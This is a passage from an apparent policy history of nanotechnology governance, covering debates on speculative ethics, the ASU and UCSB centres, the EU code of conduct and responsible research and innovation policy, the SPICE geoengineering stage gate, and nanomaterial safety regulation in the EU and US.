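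Rebecca Roache made the general version of this argument in a reply the following year. She accepted that ethical concern is limited, but thought this was a reason to direct it where it would do the most good, which depends on how much is at stake as well as how likely an outcome is. A severe outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is improbable, just as people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. She also thought that if ethicists avoided every speculative case, scientists would lack ethical guidance on some of the most important ones.

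Nordmann later answered that he had nothing against thought experiments, because they are openly imaginary. He objected to scenarios that people treat as something to prepare for. He did think it reasonable for firefighters to train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear power station, because versions of such accidents have happened before. His real disagreement with Roache is over whether to prepare for some events without precedent, as Roache would, or only for surprises in the world as people know it. Waiting for a precedent is a poor policy if a new technology could do great harm the first time something goes wrong.

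By then Nordmann had extended his criticism to anticipation itself. He argued that knowing what will happen is different from being ready for it. Physics students who were asked to run across a basketball court and drop a ball on a mark often missed even though they knew the law of inertia, whereas basketball players can do such things without relying on the law. He also thought that looking too hard for the future could make people overlook the present. Policymakers who expected the latest science to decide the future of energy were surprised by fracking, which was an old idea.

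Guston replied that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may help to perpetuate the injustices of the present. The fire-brigade kind of readiness that Nordmann recommended is also close to what Guston meant by anticipation. Urueña collects other replies that make similar points. Marianne Boenink said that good scenarios show how many ways things could go, and Simone van der Burg saw them as a way to reflect on a decision before making it. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* added that speculation lets people raise questions they might otherwise never voice.

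Urueña's own answer is to distinguish four uses of scenarios: predicting the future, planning a route to a chosen goal, exploring alternatives, and examining who is promoting a vision already in circulation, and why. Urueña thinks that Nordmann's criticisms apply mainly to prediction and are a good argument for examining existing visions. Nordmann would probably agree, since he has done this kind of work himself.

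The citizens' forum is a fair test of the dispute. Its overnight data feed for the brain was the sort of scene Nordmann disliked, and a poll showing that 40 per cent of panellists opposed it has little value. But in their recommendations, the panellists asked for better regulators, fair access and more money for treating disease. Those were demands on existing institutions, and Congress could have acted on any of them in 2008. The futuristic scenes did not stop the panellists from addressing present problems. A month's discussion of nanoparticles in sunscreen might still have been more useful, and Nordmann's point about scarce attention applies to that choice.

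### The centre at Santa Barbara

The UCSB centre was closer to an ordinary research institute. *UCSB's A Distinguished Record of Accomplishment* describes the centre's three groups, which studied risk perception, nanotechnology in the world economy, and the history of the field. The centre reported nearly 400 publications and 1,200 talks, and its researchers testified to Congress and advised federal agencies.

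Its anthropologists also held public discussions of nanotechnology for health and enhancement. They expected people to worry about medical accidents, but participants worried more about who would get the benefits, who would bear the risks, and whether problems would be dealt with fairly. The Arizona forum, using different methods, had also found that fairness mattered a great deal to the public, although equity was one of the themes that ASU had cut when its budget shrank.

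The centre's most pointed finding was that people in nanomaterials companies thought the materials were fairly risky but strongly disliked regulation. UCSB concluded that these attitudes endangered workers and that rules were probably needed, since voluntary measures were not enough. It also supported the industry, recommending that the government put more money into small companies to bring nanotechnology to market. It later extended its work to fracking, which Nordmann accused forecasters of missing.

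### After the funding ended

NSF funding for both centres ended in 2016. The Arizona centre held its final meeting that May, with 110 participants. UCSB closed its centre at the end of the summer and named the centre's former students as its most enduring legacy.

ASU kept much more of the organisation. The NISE Network reported that the university was launching an Institute and a School for the Future of Innovation in Society, along with a centre for training scientists and engaging the public. Fisher went on to direct ASU's Center for Responsible Innovation, according to EASST, the European association for social studies of science. Guston founded the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* in 2014, and Fisher later edited it. By then European governments were using similar ideas in their research policy. The centre's people therefore continued their work and its ideas remained in use, but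 mostly at a university and in a journal.

The centre's methods have spread to other institutions and fields. STIR Sessions, a series of online talks, includes studies from Mexico and a British nanotechnology laboratory. Guston has applied the approach to biology, and his publications include a 2024 article on public engagement with human genome editing (*Arizona State University's David H. Guston*). The NISE Network, which had sent hundreds of American museums nanotechnology kits with material from the centre, widened its scope to science and engineering in general.

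Citizens' panels also gained a sponsor in 2014, when NASA paid for forums in Phoenix and Boston on its plans to study and redirect asteroids. ASU helped to run them. NASA wanted to know what people thought before it chose between two mission designs, which gave these forums the connection to a real decision that the 2008 forum had lacked.

But NASA's request was unusual, and no agency made such panels or laboratory visits a routine part of American research. *Colorado School of Mines' Understanding the Sociotechnical Ecosystems of Energy Technology Research, Development, Demonstration, and Deployment*, a project description, says that energy researchers have not broadly adopted methods like Fisher's. Guston had argued that keeping foresight, engagement and integration together required large, long-term grants. Since 2016, different people have continued this work in different places, with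 whatever money they could find.

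## The European code of conduct and responsible research and innovation

The two American centres could persuade but not require scientists to think about the consequences of their work. The European Commission had more power, because it funds research across the EU and can attach conditions to its grants. In 2008 it published a code of conduct for nanotechnology research, and from 2014 it applied a broader policy, responsible research and innovation, to everything it funded. Both policies asked for a great deal, but the Commission made very little of it a condition of funding.

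### The code of 2008

The Commission had been considering a code since 2004, the year its expert group on converging technologies called for one. At first it hoped for an agreement with countries outside Europe. According to Nanowerk's *The EU code of conduct for nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2013), a dossier by the Austrian Academy of Sciences, no consensus emerged, so the Commission addressed a recommendation to the EU's member states instead. Recommendations have no binding force in EU law, but a binding law would have been difficult because the EU has little authority to harmonise national rules on research.

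The full text, in the European Commission's *A code of conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2009), sets out seven principles:

- Meaning: the public should be able to understand the research, which should respect fundamental rights and serve people's well-being.
- Sustainability: research should be safe and ethical, and should not threaten people, animals, plants or the environment, now or later.
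- Precaution: researchers should anticipate effects on health and the environment and take precautions in proportion, while still encouraging progress.
- Inclusiveness: everyone with a stake in the research should have access to information and be able to take part in decisions.
- Excellence: research should meet the best scientific standards.
- Innovation: those who govern research should encourage creativity and growth.
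- Accountability: researchers and their organisations should "remain accountable for the social, environmental and human health impacts" of their work on present and future generations.

Under the code's more specific guidelines, funders should ask for a risk assessment with every proposal. They should not fund research that could violate fundamental rights or ethical principles, such as work on artificial viruses that might cause disease. Until long-term safety studies were available, scientists should avoid research that put nano-objects into the human body, food, toys or cosmetics. Read literally, this last guideline would have stopped much of nanomedicine.

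The guideline on human enhancement was far weaker than it looked, because it ruled out only non-medical enhancement that leads to addiction and research aimed solely at illicit enhancement of the body's performance. It would have allowed most of what the American NBIC report proposed. The code did ask funders to study the ethical and social effects of nanotechnology's convergence with biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science.

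The code was voluntary. The Commission asked governments to report every year on what they had done, and promised to revise the code every two years. In September 2008 the member states' ministers only invited governments to "take note" of it. The Commission official who wrote the foreword to the published code took this as evidence that they "greatly share the Commission's commitment".

### How researchers received the code

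The Commission consulted the public in 2009 and 2010 on revising the code and received 49 replies. Ruggiu (2014), in *Responsibilisation phenomena*, reports that about 19 respondents said they were applying the code and that 61 per cent wanted to change its principles. Three quarters of respondents, and almost nine in ten of the researchers among them, thought the code should cover more than research.

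A larger survey followed within months, as part of the EU-funded NanoCode project. *Stakeholder's Attitudes towards the European Code of Conduct for Nanosciences & Nanotechnologies* (Grobe, Kreinberger and Funda, 2011) drew on 304 survey responses from ten countries and from international organisations, and on interviews and focus groups with about 150 people. The organisers had looked for people with a role in managing, funding or regulating nanotechnology, yet only 52 per cent had heard of the code. The figure was about 30 per cent in France, where the organisers had recruited more widely and reached more of the ordinary laboratory scientists whose behaviour the code was supposed to guide.

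More than 80 per cent of respondents agreed with six of the seven principles. But only 118 answered the question about whether their own organisation had adopted the code or intended to, and 25 of them said it had. That is 21 per cent of those who answered and 8 per cent of the whole sample. The true rate is probably closer to the lower figure, since people whose organisations had done nothing had more reason to skip the question. About half of those who answered a similar question about their government thought it had adopted the code, although only the Dutch government had.

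Accountability was the most disputed principle. Seventeen per cent of respondents rejected it, and the share was higher in countries with a lot of nanotechnology research. One respondent asked whether Albert Einstein should answer for Hiroshima. A physicist who measures how a nanotube conducts heat can't know or control what a company will put it in thirty years later. Translation added to the dispute, because the German and French terms came close to meaning legal liability. German participants wanted the wording changed before they would discuss adopting the code.

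Ruggiu connects this dispute with the code's limited scope. The Commission had confined the code to research on the grounds that research both creates new applications and identifies their risks. The scientists had a fair complaint, because this left them accountable to future generations for products, while the companies that would make and sell those products had no duties under the code except as researchers. Accountability can also mean, more mildly, explaining one's work and answering questions about it, but the Commission did not say which meaning it intended. It had not included the principle in its first draft, and Ruggiu found that respondents to an earlier consultation in 2007 had suggested it.

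In the Netherlands, the national research funder had to write compliance with the code into its nanotechnology grant contracts, which made a voluntary text binding for grant recipients. The Commission could have done the same with its own grants, but neither the research programme then under way nor its successor, Horizon 2020, referred to the code. Governments did not send in the annual reports, and Nanowerk's dossier suggests this may have been because they had almost nothing to report. The attempt to revise the code also failed.

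The European Commission never withdrew its *Code of conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2008). EU Monitor, a database of EU documents, lists it as valid until 31 December 9999, the date entered for measures with no end date. The EU now has binding chemicals law that covers nanomaterials in products, and the Commission has moved on to a wider policy for research.

### From a definition to six keys

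In May 2011 the Commission invited academics and officials to a workshop in Brussels on responsible research and innovation, which few of them had heard of. The official who opened the meeting told them, "We need your help to define what is responsible research and innovation." Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten (2021) tell this story in *An unfinished journey?*. All three helped to develop the policy, and René von Schomberg worked at the Commission, so they know its history well and have a stake in how people remember it.

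Von Schomberg wrote the definition that most people now cite. It describes a transparent process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another, so that new products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable. It went further than the code by including companies as well as researchers, and by addressing what innovation should be for, when most earlier work had covered only its risks. The EU's research commissioner, Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, backed the idea in 2012, and it became a "cross-cutting issue" in Horizon 2020, so every part of the programme was supposed to apply it.

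The Commission turned the definition into six themes, which it called keys: public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access to results, ethics and governance. The list puzzled academics. Von Schomberg's definition does not mention gender or open access, and nothing in it explains why these themes belong together. Owen and colleagues offer the mundane explanation that the themes were already headings in the Commission's programme on science and society. Relabelling them gave the staff continuity. Officials soon dropped governance as too hard to put into practice, although it was the key closest to the original idea.

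The Commission had considered stronger measures. A 2013 paper set out four options, the strongest of which was a legally binding initiative, and officials chose the one they called "improved business as usual".

The money was substantial for this kind of work but small for Horizon 2020. The dedicated programme, Science with and for Society, had €462 million, about 0.6 per cent of the nearly €80 billion total, and by 2020 it had funded some 150 projects on responsible research and innovation. *Improve alignment of research policy and societal values* (Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues, *Science*, 2020) uses a broader count and puts spending at €1.88 billion across more than 1,100 projects that had something to do with one of the themes. That is about 2.4 per cent of the total, roughly half the share that American law reserves for ELSI research in genomics, even though the definition is much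 looser.

### How far projects applied it

Novitzky and colleagues read Horizon 2020's policy documents and calls for proposals, interviewed 257 people, and ran a computer search through the stated objectives of all 13,644 projects then on record. For each key, they chose 10 to 12 search terms and scored every project on how often the terms appeared. They then judged how well each part of the programme had absorbed the policy.

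Most references to responsible research and innovation were superficial. The term appeared often in high-level strategy documents, less often in calls for proposals, and hardly at all in reviewers' selection criteria, so ignoring the policy did not hurt an applicant's chances. Novitzky and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 3,100 scientists with Horizon 2020 grants, most of whom did not know the term.

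The keyword search is the weakest part of this evidence. It measured the language of short project descriptions, and a laboratory could take ethics seriously without mentioning it there, or mention it and do nothing. The policy's absence from the selection criteria is much stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on interpreting project descriptions.

Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at eight of the programme's 19 parts in *Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020*, using 112 interviews. Most of the eight had no systematic way of applying the policy. The European Research Council, which had €13 billion for basic research and chose projects on scientific excellence alone, did not use the term "responsible research and innovation" in its programme documents. Some people interviewed about the council thought that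 basic researchers had no duty to engage the public, and that a section on responsibility would take up space applicants needed to show the quality of their science.

The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which pay for researchers' training and travel, looked better on paper. Applicants had to fill in a table of ethical issues, and the programme pressed for gender equality. But it told proposal reviewers to leave ethics out of their scoring because a separate board dealt with it. One reviewer recalled never really being told about the board. A specialist board may well judge ethics better than a panel of physicists, but applicants concluded that the table was a formality. "Public engagement" usually meant telling people about the research, with little chance for them to influence it.

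These two studies come from the same EU-funded project, which aimed to get the policy adopted more widely, so they do not independently confirm each other. The project's members had no reason to exaggerate the failure of an idea they supported, although a finding that more work was needed suited them.

### Horizon Europe and the programme after it

Political support had weakened well before 2020. Von Schomberg left the responsible department in 2012, and colleagues followed. A new research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, had different priorities, chiefly "open science", which means sharing data and results early and letting people outside universities take part.

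The Commission's proposal for Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027, had no dedicated line for research on responsible research and innovation. Braun and Griessler objected in *More democratic research and innovation* (2018), but the final programme did not restore one, and Science with and for Society ended. The preamble to the programme's law still says that citizens and civil society should help to design "responsible research and innovation agendas", and some calls for proposals ask for their involvement.

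Several of the keys fared better than the policy that combined them. Reviewers now score open science as part of a proposal's excellence, which Owen and colleagues think may be a first for a public research programme. Since 2022, universities and public bodies have needed a gender equality plan to receive funding. Ethics checks continue. All of these affect who gets money, and officials can verify them from documents. Nobody has found a similarly simple way to check whether a research team responded to the public.

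Negotiations over the next programme, for 2028 to 2034, are still under way. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation establishing Horizon Europe* (2025), published in July 2025, suggested a budget of €175 billion. In November 2026 the European Parliament's research committee asked for €200 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). The committee wants to keep four main parts: science excellence, competitiveness and society, innovation, and the European Research Area. Responsible research has no heading of its own, and society shares one with competitiveness. The committee also supports a high-level council to help set priorities, which would add oversight by experts, whereas the original policy wanted citizens to have a say.

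### The British framework

Britain developed its own version of responsible research and innovation at about the same time as the Commission. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published it in 2013, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main public funder in those fields, adopted it as policy. EPSRC's version has four steps: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Unlike the Commission's keys, which are topics, these steps are a process that a research team can follow on any topic.

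Suppose chemists are developing a coating of silver nanoparticles that kills bacteria on hospital bed rails. They anticipate by considering what might follow if the coating succeeds, such as silver washing into rivers or bacteria becoming resistant to it. They reflect by examining their own reasons and assumptions. They may have chosen silver because the laboratory already had it, and never asked whether better cleaning would prevent as many infections. They engage by putting these questions to nurses, cleaners and the local water company, who may raise others. They act by changing the work in response, for example by binding the silver more tightly or giving up the coating.

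The last step matters most, but it is the easiest to leave out because a team can complete the first three without changing its work. EPSRC did not prescribe how to carry out any of the four steps. UK Research and Innovation, the national body that now includes EPSRC, asks applicants to describe the ethical and responsible innovation issues their project raises, or to explain why it raises none. Owen and colleagues call the policy's uptake in Britain patchy and uneven.

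### SPICE and the stage gate

The best-known test of this approach was SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project that started in 2010, before the framework was published, with about £1.6 million of public money. It studied a form of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Its scientists, from Bristol, Cambridge and other universities, wanted to know whether fine particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, as those from the eruption of Mount Pinatubo did in 1991.

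The work took place on computers and in laboratories, except for a planned trial at a disused airfield in Norfolk. Engineers planned to fly a balloon one kilometre up and pump water to it through a hose, to see how the hose behaved in the wind. A working system would need a balloon at about 20 kilometres. They expected to spray about two bathtubs of water, too little to affect the climate.

EPSRC nevertheless required the trial to pass a stage gate. Companies use stage gates in product development to review each stage before funding the next. For the trial, an independent panel would advise EPSRC whether to release it, hold it back or stop it. Macnaghten chaired the panel, which included natural scientists, an engineer and social scientists. It met in June 2011 and applied five criteria.

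| Criterion | Panel's view |
|---|---|
| The team has identified the trial's risks, can manage them, and they are acceptable | Met |
| The trial complies with the relevant regulations | Met |
| The team has explained the nature and purpose of the project clearly | More work needed |
| The team has described possible applications and effects, and has a way to keep them under review | More work needed |
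| The team has a way to find out what the public and interested groups think | More work needed |

An ordinary safety review would have covered only the first two rows and approved the trial. The other three criteria dealt with what the trial was for and what it might lead to, the kind of question that Britain's committee on GM crops had no power to consider. The panel wanted the team to do more on all three before going ahead. In September 2011, shortly after the team had announced the trial to the press, EPSRC postponed it for about six months. By then, ETC Group and dozens of other organisations were demanding that the government cancel it.

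In May 2012 the team cancelled the trial but continued the laboratory and computer work. Matthew Watson, the Bristol scientist who led SPICE, gave two main reasons. One was that no rules existed for geoengineering experiments, which made even a harmless test of the equipment seem premature. The other was a patent application for a similar delivery system. The applicants included a member of the SPICE team and someone who had advised the workshop where the project took shape. They had applied before SPICE began, but Watson said the team as a whole learned of the application only about a year into the project.

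The stage gate therefore delayed the trial but did not stop it. None of the five criteria directly covered who stood to profit, which turned out to be one of the questions that mattered most. The delay still helped, because without it the balloon might have flown before the public knew about the patent. EPSRC could impose a delay because it controlled the money and had acted before anyone had built much, when control was, in Collingridge's terms, still easy.

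Most accounts of the stage gate come from people who designed the framework or worked with the project, so the favourable ones need some discounting. Some outside evidence on public opinion comes from workshops on SPICE that Nick Pidgeon and colleagues at Cardiff University held with members of the public. Nearly all the participants were willing to consider letting the balloon trial go ahead, but very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. They could distinguish testing a hose from deciding to alter the climate, which officials often fear the public will fail to do.

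Britain returned to the subject in 2025, when its Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments.

### Empty forms and slow science

Critics attack responsible research and innovation from opposite sides. Some call it an empty phrase or old wine in new bottles, and say that researchers meet its formal requirements without changing what they do. Others say it burdens scientists and dilutes excellence. One respondent to the NanoCode survey described the precautionary principle as the best way never to do anything. The Austrian dossier also raised the legal objection that Austria's constitution protects the freedom of science. A binding code that ranked research by its usefulness to society, or had officials check its ethics, would have to be reconciled with that.

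The two complaints are hard to combine, because a form that no reviewer scores can waste applicants' time but can't hold back a field. For Horizon 2020, the evidence supports the first complaint. Interviewees worried about losing space in applications, but neither study of the programme documents a project that the policy seriously delayed, and many of the laboratories in the STIR project had reported the opposite. SPICE better supports the second complaint, since scientists lost a cheap and physically harmless experiment. Critics would still have to explain why a public funder should have gone ahead while a patent that could benefit someone on the team was undisclosed.

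In the policy's defence, Mejlgaard, Woolley and colleagues argued in *A key moment for European science policy* (2018) that EU programmes had already brought research considerably closer to society's needs, partly by getting researchers used to new expectations, and that universities were improving on most of the themes. Some of the keys are worthwhile whatever one thinks of the policy as a whole. More than 40 per cent of the researchers supported by the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions were women, which Tabarés and colleagues tentatively link to the programme's emphasis on equality. Owen and colleagues count the community of people who learned to do this work among the policy's most lasting results. That may be right, but building such a community is a much smaller achievement than their original aim of changing how Europe innovates.

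Novitzky and colleagues argue that the principle was sound but poorly executed, and that the Commission should have put it into calls for proposals and selection criteria. There is some evidence for this, although supporters of any failed policy can blame its execution. Open science and gender equality plans changed what applicants had to do once funding depended on them. It is less clear that the rest of the policy could work this way. A reviewer can check that a university has published a gender equality plan, but would struggle to score a promise that a team will change course if the public objects. EPSRC avoided that problem with SPICE by delaying its decision until it had a specific trial to judge. That took a panel, several months and a funder willing to wait, all for one balloon, and would be hard to repeat across the more than 13,000 projects in Horizon 2020.

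## Safety rules for nanomaterials

The European expert group of 2004 left the toxicity of nanoparticles to other committees, treating it as a risk inherited from a single field. Those committees and their laboratories largely measured particles, tested them on rats and argued over definitions. This was the least visionary work of the period, but it has had a more lasting effect on law than the NBIC programme or the code of conduct. The EU has binding duties for makers of nanomaterials, and the United States has a mandatory reporting rule. But both arrived late, and companies have supplied much less information than regulators expected.

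### Why weight is a poor trigger

Chemicals law usually regulates a substance according to its chemical identity and the amount a company makes. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law of 2006, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it, and must submit more safety data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. This works reasonably well for ordinary chemicals, since larger quantities usually reach more people and testing is expensive.

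A nanomaterial may meet neither criterion. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paint, but in much smaller particles it is a transparent ingredient in sunscreen. The chemical formula is the same, but a solid reacts at its surface, and a gram of small particles has far more surface area than a gram of large ones.

A sphere of diameter *d* has a surface area of π*d*² and a volume of π*d*³/6. Its mass is the volume times the density, so dividing area by mass gives a surface area per gram of 6/(density × diameter). With a density of 4 grams per cubic centimetre, close to that of titanium dioxide, the results are:

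- For a 10-micrometre particle (0.001 cm), 6/(4 × 0.001) = 1,500 square centimetres per gram. That is 0.15 square metres, or about two and a half sheets of A4 paper.
- For a 10-nanometre particle (0.000001 cm), 6/(4 × 0.000001) = 1,500,000 square centimetres per gram. That is 150 square metres, or more than half a tennis court.

A company that makes only the finer powder, at 900 kilograms a year, doesn't have to register under REACH. Its powder has as much surface area as 900 tonnes of the coarser one, an amount that would fall into the second-highest of the law's four tiers.

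Surface area is only a rough guide to danger, however. A particle that dissolves quickly in the lungs acts much like any other dissolved chemical, and a long fibre can do damage that a round particle cannot. A threshold based on surface area would be better than one based on mass, but it would still be an indirect measure of harm, like the computing power thresholds in AI law.

A separate problem was that regulators could treat the nanoscale and coarser forms of a chemical as the same substance. REACH covered nanomaterials from the start, as the German Environment Agency explains, but it did not require information on the features that distinguish them from coarser forms. A company could therefore register titanium dioxide using tests on coarse powder and sell the fine powder under the same registration. In the United States, EPA decided in 2008 that a nanoscale version of a chemical already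 on its list did not need the review required for new chemicals. Carbon nanotubes did need that review, because their atoms are arranged differently from those of graphite.

### Deciding what counts

In 2011 the European Commission recommended a definition of nanomaterials for use across EU law. A material qualifies if at least half of its particles, by number rather than weight, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. A powder with equal numbers of 50-nanometre and 1-micrometre particles therefore qualifies. Each large particle weighs 8,000 times as much as a small one, so the small particles make up only about 0.01 per cent of the powder's weight. If they made up 45 per cent of the particles, the powder would not qualify, although toxicity is not thought to change at that point.

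The Commission had promised to review the definition by 2014, but the review ran until 2021 (European Commission, 2022). In June 2022 it published a revised definition, which covers only solid particles and otherwise keeps the main features of the old one. The French health and safety agency, ANSES (2023), called the new definition too restrictive and warned that it could weaken protection of health and the environment.

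So far the revision has had little effect, because a recommendation does not change laws that use their own definitions. OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026), a collection of reports from governments and other bodies, records that the European Parliament refused to align food law with the revised definition. REACH still used the 2011 version in June 2025, according to the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025).

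### The European duties

The European Commission concluded in 2012 that REACH needed specific requirements for nanomaterials. It adopted them in December 2018 in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881*, and they took effect on 1 January 2020. The regulation requires companies to describe the size, shape and surface of each "nanoform" of a registered substance and to show that each is safe. Companies may group similar nanoforms if they can justify it.

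The regulation also changes several standard tests that can mislead when the substance is a particle:

- The basic test for short-term poisoning gives the substance to animals by mouth. For nanoforms, the animals must inhale it instead, unless people are unlikely to be exposed.
- The usual first test for genetic damage uses bacteria. Some nanoparticles cannot get through a bacterium's cell wall, so a clean result may mean only that they stayed outside. Companies must then test mammalian cells.
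- Chemists often predict whether a substance will build up in living things by comparing how well it dissolves in an oily liquid and in water. This often does not work for nanoparticles, so companies must look at whether the particles stay dispersed in water.

These changes made good use of the previous fifteen years of toxicology, since writing them required knowing how the old tests fail. But the regulation did not change the one-tonne threshold, and it requires only companies above 10 tonnes a year to consider certain further particle properties that might affect the hazard.

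Companies were slow to comply. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which runs REACH, expected new data on about 300 substances. CIRS Group's *ECHA Requires Companies to Provide More Data on Nanoforms* reports that the agency had received submissions for only 36. Half of the dossiers failed a basic check for completeness, according to the news service Chemycal. The expected number was disputed. The Nanotechnology Industries Association reported that ECHA had reduced it from 375, and that a pigment makers' group thought 30 per cent of the entries it had checked on the EU's list of nanomaterials were wrong. Even if 30 per cent of the 300 substances did not belong in ECHA's estimate, companies had reported on fewer than one in five of the rest.

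Five years later, the German Federal Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025) called the duties a good first step but found that many dossiers still lacked the required data. Germany's contribution to the OECD collection gives several reasons: companies have no duty to update old dossiers, ECHA has checked only a few, and the rules on grouping are too complicated to apply with confidence. Also, if a customer such as a paint maker buys a coarse powder and grinds it into a nanoform, nobody has to register the result.

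The Commission planned to address some of these problems in a general revision of REACH, but its internal review board rejected the draft in September 2025. In April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal, as National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports. She said companies needed legal certainty. The 2020 duties therefore remain in force, with the old definition and the gaps that Germany found.

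The EU kept its notification rule for nanomaterials in cosmetics despite a more direct challenge. Companies must notify the Commission six months before they sell a cosmetic that contains nanomaterials, and the Commission proposed to drop this requirement as a duplicate. Personal Care Insights' *EU reaches landmark Omnibus VI deal* reports that the Parliament and the member states restored it when they negotiated the final text in 2026. The member states gave the whole package final approval that November, according to Dobler (2026), in *Chemikalien-Omnibus*.

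### The American reporting rule

EPA began by asking companies to volunteer information. After nearly a year, 29 had done so and four were willing to discuss testing, according to Denison, a scientist at the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (EDF). EPA estimated in January 2009 that it had information on only about 10 per cent of the nanomaterials that might be on sale.

EPA took eight more years to make reporting compulsory. It proposed a rule in April 2015 and issued the final version in January 2017, and the rule took effect that August. EDF (2017) blamed the delay on opposition from industry and from other parts of the federal government. Companies must report once on each material, giving its identity, the amount they make, its uses, how workers and the environment are exposed to it, and any safety data they already have, but they do not have to run new tests. EPA also stressed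 that the rule was not a finding that nanoscale materials cause harm.

EPA had expected about 285 companies to report each year in the three years up to 2024, but EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024) says that it received 27 submissions in the whole period. By May 2025 the total since the rule began was 90, with only one in the previous twelve months. The exemptions explain some of the shortfall, since companies need not report a material that EPA has already reviewed as a new chemical, or one without novel properties. But EPA knew about those exemptions when it made its forecast. The submissions alone don't show whether there were far fewer reportable materials than EPA believed or whether many companies did not report them.

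EPA's older power to review new chemicals has done more. Since 2005 it has received almost 300 notices for nanoscale materials, many of them carbon nanotubes. Because it has little data on them, it usually allows production only under conditions. Workers must wear protective equipment, factories must not release the material into rivers or lakes, and companies must keep to the uses they described. This cautious approach does not need a special law for nanotechnology. But it applies only to chemicals that count as new, so a nanotube maker has to accept these conditions before selling anything, while a company with a nanoscale version of an old chemical only has to file a report.

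### Limits for workers

People who make nanomaterials breathe in more of them than anyone else. In 2011 NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety, recommended limits in workplace air of 2.4 milligrams per cubic metre for fine titanium dioxide and 0.3 milligrams for ultrafine. It thus treated two sizes of the same substance differently, which chemicals law had failed to do. It recommended a limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre for carbon nanotubes and nanofibres in 2013, and 0.9 micrograms for silver nanomaterials in 2021.

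These limits are advisory, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets binding ones, has never issued a limit specific to a nanomaterial. But people also use NIOSH's figures outside the United States. Austrian researchers, working for a Luxembourg company that makes nanotubes for batteries, recently measured the dust from shredding used batteries. The OECD collection reports that the shredding released nanotubes, but at levels below NIOSH's limit. These were laboratory-scale tests, and a full-size recycling plant might be dustier.

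In April 2025 the health department sent layoff notices to nearly 900 NIOSH employees, most of the institute's staff. It recalled more than 300 of them in May and withdrew the remaining notices in January 2026. The President's 2026 budget request would have ended NIOSH's nanotechnology funding. Congress kept the institute's overall budget roughly level, but that does not guarantee funding for its nanotechnology work.

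Some of that work now addresses new problems. The National Science and Technology Council reports that NIOSH researchers adapted methods for identifying carbon nanotubes so that they could detect tiny plastic particles in human brain, kidney and liver tissue. The researchers have also studied the fumes from 3D printers and proposed a provisional exposure range for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, until they can set a formal limit.

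### Agreeing on how to test

Rules that require safety data depend on good test methods. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, publishes standard methods for testing chemicals. Its members agree to accept each other's results from tests that follow these methods, which saves money and reduces animal testing. In 2006 the OECD set up a working party on manufactured nanomaterials, whose members divided up the testing of about a dozen common ones. In 2013 the OECD concluded that its existing methods were mostly suitable for nanomaterials but that some needed adapting.

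Adapting test methods to nanomaterials has been slow. The OECD published a method for checking whether nanoparticles stay dispersed in water in 2017, and updated its inhalation tests around the same time. Its guideline for measuring particle size distribution came out in 2022, eleven years after the EU adopted a definition that depends on that measurement. In the meantime laboratories used different methods, and two laboratories could disagree about whether the same powder was a nanomaterial. Some of this delay was unavoidable, since several laboratories have to get the same result before a method can become a standard. But companies can hardly supply data when there is no agreed method for producing it, and Germany still listed missing test methods among the main obstacles in 2025.

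### What the safety work achieved

Nanomaterials have caused neither a public health disaster nor a backlash like the one against GM crops. The National Science and Technology Council partly credits the safety research, arguing that it builds public confidence and gives companies regulatory certainty, which brings products to market faster.

Carbon nanotubes are the best evidence for this view. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh injected them into the abdomens of mice and found that long, straight ones caused inflammation and scarring like that from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. NIOSH published its limit five years later, when the industry was still small, so manufacturers had a warning and a recommended limit before many workers had been exposed. In October 2024 the EU classified certain nanotubes as presumed human carcinogens. By contrast, British factory inspectors described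 the harm from asbestos in 1898, and Britain did not ban the last type until 1999.

Sceptics can answer that most nanomaterials were never very dangerous. German authorities began to evaluate nanoscale zinc oxide, a common sunscreen ingredient, in 2017. National Law Review reports that by 2024 the environment agency had concluded that the forms it had data on were about as toxic to aquatic life as other zinc compounds, although it could not rule out an effect specific to nanoparticles. Those forms are still very toxic to aquatic life, but ordinary zinc rules would have dealt with that toxicity.

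Even the nanotube case gives only partial support to rules for nanomaterials as a class. The EU's classification describes a dangerous fibre, a tube at least 5 micrometres long and between 30 nanometres and 3 micrometres thick. It therefore includes tubes far too thick to be nanomaterials and leaves out the thinnest ones. Germany's workplace safety institute, BAuA, had already argued in *Do we need a legal definition for "nanomaterials" in occupational health and safety regulation?* that its field did not need a uniform category of nanomaterials.

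The rules also can't explain why nothing went badly wrong before they took effect in 2017 and 2020. Hundreds of products were already on sale by January 2008, when Andrew Maynard, then chief scientist of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, complained that the development of coherent safety policy was "painfully slow" (Maynard, 2008). Research, EPA's conditions on new chemicals and companies' own caution might explain the lack of serious harm, but so might a modest hazard.

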